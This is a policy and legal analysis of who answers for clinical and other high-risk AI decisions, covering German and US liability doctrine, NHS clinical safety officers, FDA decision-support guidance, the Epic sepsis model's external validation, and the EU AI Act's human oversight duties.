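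In Germany, this can happen without any special offence for compliance staff. The German act implementing the regulation makes it a crime to put a device on the market when there is good reason to suspect that it endangers patients. Many duties of this kind fall on the business, but the criminal code extends offences that only a business owner could otherwise commit to anyone the owner has expressly appointed to carry out the owner's duties on their own responsibility. A parallel rule covers administrative fines. Liability therefore depends more on the duties a person is given than on their title. A compliance person whose contract lets them decide whether the company may sell a device is much more exposed than a colleague who only gathers documents for a director to sign.

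People can also commit a crime in Germany by failing to act, if they had a legal duty to prevent the harm. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction of a man who headed both the legal department and internal audit at Berlin's street-cleaning company. He knew that the company was overcharging residents and did not alert its leadership. The court added that compliance officers will generally have a duty to prevent crimes connected with their company's business. That remark was not necessary to decide the case, which did not involve medical software. But a compliance officer at a device company who knows of a dangerous fault and keeps quiet could not safely assume that only the company will be held responsible.

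German employment law limits an employee's liability for losses they cause their employer. The employer normally bears the loss if the employee was slightly negligent, and the two share it if the negligence was ordinary. The employee usually bears most or all of the loss only in cases of gross negligence or intent. These rules do not protect an outside consultant, who needs a contractual limit on liability or insurance instead.

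### United States v. Park

In American law, responsibility starts with the power to prevent a violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA told him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. Park asked his vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found that conditions had improved, but there was still rodent-contaminated food.

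The government charged both the company and Park under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which also governs medical devices. Acme pleaded guilty. Park argued that he had delegated the matter to people he trusted and could not have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975. Under its ruling, prosecutors must show that the defendant's position in the company gave him or her the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the defendant failed to do so. They don't have to prove that the defendant took part in the violation or intended it. A defendant can argue that he or she was powerless to prevent it. If there is evidence for that, the government must prove otherwise beyond a reasonable doubt.

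This "responsible corporate officer" doctrine has put device executives in prison. Norian, a subsidiary of the device maker Synthes, promoted a bone cement for spinal surgery, a use the FDA had not approved, and three patients died during operations in which surgeons used it. Four executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible corporate officers, and in 2011 a judge sentenced them to between five and nine months in prison. They had been personally involved in the events, and the judge took their conduct into account when sentencing them.

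Under the doctrine, liability depends on the power to prevent a violation. An adviser may shape a product in detail and still not answer for it, because someone else could decline the advice. Park had left the daily running of the warehouse to others, but he answered for it because he could have had it cleaned. Suppose a physician on the sepsis panel had warned that the software was unsafe and the chief executive released it anyway, in breach of the Act. The physician would have a good defence, because she had no power to stop the release. Her warning would strengthen the case against the chief executive, although the prosecution would not strictly need it. If the company had instead made her an officer with a veto over release, she could have stopped the product and would have had reason to fear prosecution if she let it through.

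Three of the nine justices dissented in Park's case. Justice Potter Stewart accepted that the law could punish an executive's negligence, but he thought the trial judge had failed to tell the jury to look for it. On his reading, the instructions let jurors convict Park simply for being in charge. The objection has force where a company is too large for its president to check every site. The majority answered that people who choose to run businesses affecting public health accept a demanding duty of foresight, and that the law does not require them to do the impossible.

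The doctrine also applies only when someone has broken the Act, for example by selling a device without the necessary authorisation. A model can comply with the Act and still miss a patient with sepsis. Some decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a device, so device violations cannot arise from it. A hospital's medical director does not commit a crime under this doctrine by keeping a lawful product that performs poorly on her wards.

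### England's clinical safety officers

In England, the NHS has two safety standards for health IT that bring a named person closer to the ward. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy and use the systems. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) sets out DCB0160, which has its legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and covers a system's deployment, use, maintenance and retirement. The 2018 version extended the standard to medical devices, which it had previously excluded. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* states that NHS organisations must comply with DCB0160, and that buyers routinely check whether a manufacturer has followed DCB0129.

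Both standards require a clinical safety officer. The *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) of ELFT, an NHS trust in east London, says the officer must be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician who has a current professional registration and knows how to manage risk in a clinical setting. The EU's compliance person may be a lawyer or an engineer, but the clinical safety officer must answer to a body outside the employer, such as the General Medical Council, that can strike them off.

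The work centres on a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The log lists the ways the system could harm patients and the measures against each. The report sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, and the officer reviews and approves it. For the sepsis software, the manufacturer's officer might record that the model is unreliable in the first hour of care. The hospital's officer would have to ask what happens on her own wards during that hour, and might insist that nurses continue their usual sepsis checks whatever the software shows.

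Even with the officer's approval, a system goes live only when the organisation's senior management authorises deployment and accepts the remaining risk under DCB0160. Senior management first nominates the officer and gives her the resources for the job. ELFT gives its officer a seat on the board that reviews deployments, safety case reports and safety events, where she can object but the others may outvote her.

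In practice she may be able to delay a system for a long time. If she refuses to approve the safety case, the hospital can't show that it has followed a standard it must follow, and managers who go ahead anyway will have a written objection on file when something goes wrong. Whether this amounts to a veto depends on how much the managers fear that record. An officer who does the job for half a day a week alongside a full clinical load will find it harder to keep refusing than one with protected time and direct access to the chief executive. The standards also focus on systems, so she has no automatic role in an individual patient's treatment.

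These arrangements may change. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026. The trade news site HTN reports that NHS England asked whether the standards should still apply to medical devices and whether the NHS should adopt different ones instead. Exempting devices would spare manufacturers some duplicate paperwork. It would also remove a clinician's written judgement about the local use of software that regulators consider medically important, unless a replacement required the same from hospitals.

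### The UK National Commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, set up a National Commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025. The commission was advisory and had no statutory powers, so its proposals needed the government's agreement. According to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who choose to answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the figure is a poor guide to opinion across the health service. According to the commission's minutes, its members agreed that uncertainty about liability was significantly holding back the use of AI in healthcare.

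The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes one of them, a "shared-responsibility model" under which manufacturers, hospitals and other care organisations, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. A manufacturer's sales contract with a hospital should set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both. The commission hoped that this would stop frontline staff from carrying full responsibility after deployment without the support they need. It also recommended tools to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for a product, and asked the health department to bring organisations together so that patients have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

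For the sepsis software, such a contract might oblige the manufacturer to report any drop in accuracy and the hospital to track missed cases. That would help the ward doctor, who can do neither, and give the medical director figures to act on. But a contract between two organisations does not by itself show a patient's family which person should explain what happened. In discussing the evidence stage, Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* argued that poorly defined responsibility was more dangerous than shared responsibility. The network, which helps the NHS adopt new technology, wanted explicit roles that do not overlap, with clinical safety officers to support them. Its proposal comes closer to solving the problem of many hands, although strict boundaries can leave gaps when a fault arises from the interaction between the software and the way a ward uses it.

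Other recommendations would strengthen control over the manufacturer. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed staged authorisation to the L-plates of learner drivers. A new model would first be used under close supervision, then more widely if it performed well on real patients. The commission also wanted continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator, including fines for manufacturers that break the law.

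Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims and complaints, praised the commission for recognising that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for faults they could not realistically control. But it was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendation to update product liability law. The commission says the manufacturer should answer for a software error, but under current law the patient's lawyer may still find the doctor easiest to sue. On the day the commission's report came out, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on how its existing indemnity schemes work when AI is involved.

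Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. Acceptance does not yet give anyone a new duty. The government has promised a timetable, with responsibilities for each recommendation, by spring 2027. The MHRA promised to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers may change AI devices after release, and to consult in 2027 on which products count as devices and how strictly to regulate them.

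### Device law and the AI Act

In the EU, an AI medical device may fall under both device law and the AI Act. The AI Act treats it as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Device law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer is the provider under the Act and can keep one set of technical documents for both laws, and the notified body checks compliance with both in one assessment. The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to these products.

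The two laws complement each other on who is in charge. Device law requires the manufacturer to have a registered compliance person but has few rules for the hospital ward. The AI Act has no equivalent role, although it requires a provider to set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff. Unlike device law, it also requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If both laws applied in full to the sepsis software, the company would have a named compliance person and the hospital would have an overseer.

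In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would loosen this connection by moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to AI devices, and the Commission would have to bring them in through further rules under device law. Manufacturers have a reasonable case for the change. They already manage risks, keep technical files and monitor products under a strict regime, and complying with a second set of rules would take time that small companies may not have.

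In that case, the hospital's duties are most at risk. When the Commission writes such rules, the AI Act requires it to take account of the design requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and the technical means for human oversight. This requirement does not mention the deployer's duty to appoint capable overseers, which is in a separate section of the Act. A manufacturer might therefore still have to build software that a doctor can override, while EU law no longer required the hospital to give any doctor the training and authority to override it. Legislators could close the gap by adding a duty on hospitals to device law.

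The proposal would remove the detailed list of degrees and years of experience for the Article 15 role and keep the general requirement of expertise. A small manufacturer could also use an outside person who is available when needed, rather than permanently and continuously. These changes could help a start-up hire someone who understands machine learning but lacks four years in regulatory affairs. They could also let a company appoint someone too inexperienced, or too rarely present, to challenge its managers.

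The European Parliament's public health committee has approved amendments that largely retain the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The revision will become law only if the full Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the same text. Until a revision takes effect, manufacturers must follow Article 15 as it stands.

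## When does US law treat the clinician as the one who decides?

In the United States, a company that makes software to advise clinicians may have no duties under device law. Congress created this exemption in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The reasoning is that a clinician who can check a recommendation herself still makes the decision, so a regulator doesn't need to review the software first.

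The software must meet four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it reads each of them.

1. **Inputs.** The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings are not.
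2. **Medical information.** The software displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or published studies and guidelines.
3. **Advice to a professional.** The software supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Advice to patients does not qualify, and neither does software that directs or replaces the professional's judgement.
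4. **Independent review.** The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and does not intend her to rely primarily on it when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

The first three criteria mostly describe the product. The fourth, independent review, concerns what a clinician can do with it, and shifts the work of checking from FDA to clinicians. When FDA reviews a device before sale, its staff examine the maker's evidence once, on behalf of all later patients. They do no such review for exempt software. The maker decides for itself whether the product qualifies, supplies the background information, and leaves each clinician to check the recommendation. FDA counts licensed nurses, pharmacists and technologists as health care professionals, so the person checking may never have learned how to assess a statistical model.

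Congress allowed FDA to bring an exempt product back under device law if the agency finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Before doing so, FDA must propose an order and take public comments.

The four criteria apply to the product and place no duty on the hospital. Nobody has to name the clinician, train her or give her time to check. She can therefore be the decision-maker under device law without being an overseer.

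### What the clinician has to be able to see

FDA recommends that makers provide four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

- the intended use, the intended professional user and the patient population;
- the medical information that the software needs as input, how staff should obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
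- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

A maker may choose another approach if it still lets the clinician review the basis for the advice. But FDA expects an adequate explanation even when the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against information overload and asks makers to start with the details that matter most to the decision.

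Two of FDA's examples show that this information can determine whether a program is regulated as a device. Both programs rank authorised treatments by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression, and neither decision is urgent. The cancer program's maker supplies the full study reports with a short summary of each study's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. FDA does not regard that program as a device. The depression program lacks the full reports, the matching studies and the warnings, so FDA does regard it as a device. If its maker added them and left the ranking unchanged, device law would no longer apply. The ranking would be no more accurate, but a psychiatrist would have a better chance of noticing if the main study had excluded patients like hers.

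In another example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but FDA still classes it as a device because the clinician can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables most influenced the advice.

That last demand is hard to meet when a model's maker cannot easily trace its answers to a few variables. The guidance mentions AI only briefly, as one of several methods a maker might describe. The law firm Covington notes that FDA has not explained how newer generative AI products, such as medical chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria.

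### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing its 2022 version, and made a small correction on 29 January. In 2022, FDA interpreted "recommendations" to mean a list of options, so it treated software that gave a single answer as a device, even if only one answer made clinical sense. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one answer makes clinical sense, provided the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program could suggest one specific antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

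The change sensibly removes the need to add an inferior option just to make a list. But a doctor given a list has to choose, whereas she can accept a single suggestion without considering an alternative. Covington points out that the guidance does not define when only one option is "clinically appropriate". FDA also still reads the statute as making single-answer software a device. It has only chosen not to enforce the rules, and it could reverse that choice without a new law.

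FDA made a smaller change to its treatment of urgent decisions. In 2022 it said that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, which concerns advice to professionals, although the statute does not mention urgency there. It now relies mainly on the requirement for independent review, arguing that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation. The Act's wording supports this reasoning better, but most software for urgent decisions is still a device.

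FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The calculation might be almost identical, but the doctor has far less time to question the result. FDA has not said where between these two cases a decision becomes time-critical.

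### A drug warning and a sepsis alert

Suppose a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient who takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. The combination can cause severe muscle damage, and simvastatin's labelling lists clarithromycin among the drugs that must not be used with it. The hospital's software displays a warning and links to the labelling. On another ward, software predicts imminent sepsis from a patient's record and sounds an alarm.

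| Criterion | Drug-interaction warning | Alert for imminent sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met: the software compares the names of prescribed drugs | Met if it uses only separate test results and occasional vital signs |
| Medical information | Met: it uses prescriptions and approved labelling | Met on the same condition |
| Advice to a professional | Met: it notifies the doctor of a known risk and leaves the decision to her | Not met: it gives a specific diagnostic output, with an alarm |
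| Independent review | Met if the doctor can see the drugs, the source and any gaps in the record | Not met: the decision is time-critical |
| Result | Not a device | A device |

The doctor can check the drug warning by opening the label and finding the two drug names. She may also have information the software lacks, for instance that the patient stopped taking simvastatin last month. The label and her knowledge are enough to decide whether to reject the warning or act on it.

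The sepsis alert remains a device no matter how much its maker discloses. A doctor can examine the patient, but she cannot work out within minutes whether a model has weighed its many inputs sensibly. FDA's list of products it intends to regulate includes software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional. The alert's inputs could also make it a device. In a similar example, software that analyses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen measurements to detect deterioration fails all four criteria, and FDA considers such repeated measurements a pattern.

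### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals widely used Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. Epic developed the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Ward staff saw the scores and alerts. Epic said administrators at customer hospitals could see the formula and the inputs, and that its customer website included accuracy figures. So a hospital's managers could investigate the model, but a doctor answering an alert realistically could not.

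In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The researchers first measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest. They used the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

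At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what doctors had already noticed, since only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

The study used past records from a single health system. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers were supposed to do before using it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the 0.63, which does not depend on any threshold. Epic had also trained the model on a different definition of sepsis, which may explain part of the gap.

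The first version also used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could therefore raise the score, then mistake the increase for independent confirmation of her suspicion. To avoid that mistake, she needed to know the score's inputs as well as the score itself. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, reported that the model ranked patients no better than chance when they excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis.

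In 2022, Epic revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and rely less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. Mass General Brigham and four US health systems later tested this version. Local training gives hospital staff more insight into the model, although little of that insight may reach the doctor on the ward.

The FDA has also become more involved. Its 2022 guidance described sepsis alerts as devices, and in April 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool made by Prenosis. The agency examines evidence of such a product's accuracy before hospitals can buy it, a review that a doctor could not carry out during a night shift.

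### The disclosure rule for electronic records

A second federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), tried to give clinicians more information about predictive tools. ONC's certification programme for electronic health records is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. ONC could therefore reach most hospitals and office-based physicians by changing the certification requirements.

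A rule published in January 2024 required developers of certified systems to disclose 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied, starting in January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), users had to be able to find out who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what its known risks were, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Critics and supporters often called the result a "model card". The rule also required developers to manage the tools' risks. It covered sepsis alerts and readmission scores whether or not FDA regulated them. It set no minimum accuracy, so a developer could comply by disclosing that its tool performed badly.

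ONC proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 as part of a larger deregulation package, HTI-5. The law firm Reed Smith says the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation. The proposal would have dropped 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, dropped only 14, but it removed the model cards in full. It also ended the duty to manage risks and keep the disclosures up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

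ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and federal rules against discrimination in healthcare. The first argument is plausible, because few doctors will read about training data during a ward round. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole package, not just the cards.

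Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the cards' main readers were the hospital teams that buy software and monitor its safety. These teams have time to read 31 entries before a purchase and can later compare them with the tool's performance. If this is right, low use at the bedside is a poor measure of the cards' value. A medical director deciding whether to keep a sepsis model would lose more from the repeal than a ward doctor would.

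Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group might get it easily, while a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to assess it.

Nonalgorithmic also warns that many tools fall outside FDA's device review, leaving the discrimination rules as the only federal minimum standard for them. Section 520(o)(1)(E) still gives makers a reason to explain their products, because software that hides the basis for its recommendations does not qualify for the exemption. But FDA does not check the explanation before sale. If a maker misjudges its product's status or describes the product poorly, FDA may not contact it until hospitals have used the software for years.

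### Possible review and actual review

The exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, and it does not require anyone to check that clinicians do so. A maker can satisfy the test by supplying every item on FDA's list, even if no doctor ever reads them. ONC's account of the model cards suggests that this is realistic.

FDA partly answers this in its reasoning about automation bias. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act without a prompt. An alert from a sepsis model might lead a doctor to give antibiotics to a patient who does not need them, and the absence of an alert might lead her to overlook a sick patient. FDA argues that urgency makes this bias worse because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. For urgent decisions, it therefore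 takes account of how clinicians are likely to behave. It does not accept disclosure as enough and keeps the software under device law.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's analysis, criticises this reasoning on the grounds that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the only source FDA cites for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That article is weak support, although researchers have since measured the bias in medicine and elsewhere. The point about physicians' experience is less convincing, because a doctor who is very good at making urgent decisions may still have no time to read a validation study before making one.

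FDA's test works less well for routine advice. Suppose a doctor receives 60 drug warnings in a shift and would need two minutes to check the source of each. Each warning passes the test on its own, because two minutes is a reasonable time to spend on a prescription, but checking all 60 would take two hours, and she could not do that and still see her patients. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant to the patient, so the figures don't prove carelessness, but they do show that clinicians can reject advice as automatically as they can accept it.

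It makes sense to base the test on the maker's intentions and the product's design, because a company needs to know before sale whether device law applies. If the answer depended on what doctors read, the same software could be a device in a busy hospital and exempt in a quiet one, for reasons its maker could not control. The exemption does not settle who pays when a doctor follows bad advice, which is a question for malpractice law.

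FDA says that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software allows independent review. A test could include deliberately wrong recommendations and measure how many of them clinicians catch in the time they would have on a normal shift, though FDA does not ask for this design. Such a test would still show little about how well clinicians catch errors after a year of use, when they have grown used to the software.

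After that, only records from real use can show whether people are reviewing the advice. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). These figures show that human review changed outcomes, which a maker's description of its algorithm could not show. They do not show whether each reversal was correct, and these clinicians were assigned to review requests, unlike a ward doctor who sees a warning while doing something else.

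## What does the EU AI Act require of the person who oversees a high-risk system?

The EU AI Act requires nothing directly of the overseer. Instead, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must choose suitable people and support them. An overseer who approves every output without looking does not personally break the Act, but her employer may break it by giving her the job without training or authority. The Act still goes further than US law on exempt clinical software, under which hospitals do not have to train clinicians or give them time to check the software's advice.

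The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system becomes high-risk. The system can be a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law requires outside assessment. Most sepsis software would qualify this way, as a medical device. Its intended use can also be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and assessing eligibility for public benefits.

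A town council might buy software to score housing benefit claims, with a caseworker who sees each score before deciding whether to pay. The council would be the deployer, and the caseworker would be the overseer if the council had given her that task. Some of the Act's protections would apply to this council but not to the hospital with the sepsis software.

### A human reviewer does not change the classification

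Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, the council's supplier could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its software only advises a caseworker. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the draft provides that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a person who checks the output does not change what the system is for. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that human involvement is still required for compliance. The opposite rule would be absurd, because a reviewer's signature could take a system off the high-risk list and so remove the duty to train that reviewer.

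In some cases, what people do can still affect whether the high-risk rules apply. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is exempt from those rules if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has finished, detects departures from past decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. Writing a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications may count as a narrow procedural task, but not if the software works out the necessary qualifications itself. The exceptions never cover profiling, which means assessing people by their personal characteristics. Scoring each housing benefit claimant would probably be profiling, so the council's software would stay high-risk however carefully caseworkers checked the scores.

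The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026 and may change the text. Even a final version would be the Commission's interpretation, which courts do not have to follow.

### What the provider must build

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the help of a suitable interface. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. Article 14 refers in particular to risks that remain after the Act's other safeguards, such as those on accuracy and data quality, have been applied. A provider therefore cannot sell an inaccurate system and rely on its customers' staff to catch the errors.

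The provider may build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The housing benefit software might block a rejection until the caseworker has opened the claimant's file. Or the provider might instruct the council to have a second caseworker re-examine a sample of rejections every week. In both cases the provider chooses the measure before the system goes on sale, without having seen the office where people will use it. The measures must be as demanding as the system's risks, autonomy and context of use require.

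Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must make possible for the overseer.

| Ability | What it could mean for the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that scores are less reliable for self-employed claimants, and can notice a sudden rise in low scores |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept a score even when the file contradicts it |
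| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 70 is a probability or only a ranking |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can pay a claim that received a low score |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt a batch of claims without losing or corrupting them |

The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility makes sense, because a stop button matters much more for software that sends payments than for software that displays a number. But a provider could also use this wording to argue that a tool for explaining each score would cost too much for the risk involved.

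The fourth ability is close to override authority, but Article 14 governs only the system's design. It requires that the software let the caseworker reject a score. The council decides whether she needs her manager's approval to do so. If the council required a manager's signature for every override and none for accepting a score, the software would let her reject a score, but she would not have the authority to do so on her own.

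The list fits software that produces one output at a time and then waits for a person. It fits AI agents less well, since they plan and carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes fairly stable systems with clearly separated human roles, and that its approach to oversight suits agents poorly. An agent processing benefit claims might have requested documents, written to a landlord and closed the file before the caseworker saw anything to override. She could still stop it, but stopping it would not undo those steps. The paper also notes that many agents will not be high-risk systems, so Article 14 will not apply to them.

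### The duty to make people aware of automation bias

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. They also question whether the Act should have regulated the risk of bias itself instead of requiring awareness of it.

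Effective oversight also depends on context. Suppose the caseworker can accept a score in ten seconds but needs ten minutes to investigate and justify a different decision. With 80 claims to finish, she may agree with the software even if she knows all about automation bias. The provider could redesign the screen to make disagreeing quicker, but only the council can reduce the number of claims.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that awareness is also hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether the software displayed a warning or whether the caseworker attended a course, but cannot easily tell whether she had the warning in mind when she rejected a particular claim. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI.

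A warning on the screen may not be enough to comply, however, because Article 14's first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. If a provider's own tests showed that trained staff accepted nearly every wrong score despite the warning, the provider would struggle to defend the design. But Article 14 does not expressly require such a test or set a pass mark for one.

### Two people for a face match

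The Act's strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The rule does not cover checks that only confirm a person is who they claim to be. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. If a stadium lawfully used such a system to find banned fans, two qualified staff members would each have to confirm the match before anyone removed the fan.

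The benefit depends on whether the two people judge separately. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 1% of the false matches (0.1 × 0.1), but only 81% of the true ones (0.9 × 0.9). If the second checker copies the first, the stadium still acts on 10% of false matches and has paid for an extra person. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests that copying is not enough, but the article does not expressly require the deployer to hide the first checker's answer from the second.

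The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception has to be made in law, so a police force cannot exempt itself. Where a legislature uses the exception, the second check is no longer required, even though a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Police who use a system to identify someone after the event, for instance from recorded video, still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

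### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, chiefly to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act does not set a minimum qualification, number of training hours or maximum caseload, and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The duty to provide support is the closest Article 26 comes to requiring that overseers have enough time. A caseworker with 45 seconds for each claim could reasonably argue that she lacks the necessary support, though an authority or court would have to agree.

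A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The council would be responsible for the income records it feeds into the software, but not for a credit file that the software obtains directly from another company. A deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months unless other law sets a different period.

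If the council has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the responsible authority. After a serious incident, which can include a death, a serious injury or a breach of fundamental rights, the council must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

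The duty to suspend falls on the organisation, and Article 26 does not specify who inside it must decide. A council caseworker may notice that the software keeps giving low scores to people who have recently moved house, but have power only over the claims she handles. The manager who could switch the system off may never see those claims. To meet its duty, the council needs a way for her to report the problem to someone who can suspend the system.

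Some deployers must also describe their oversight in advance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. Any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment covers who may be affected, the particular risks to them, how the deployer will carry out human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must normally send the results to the authority.

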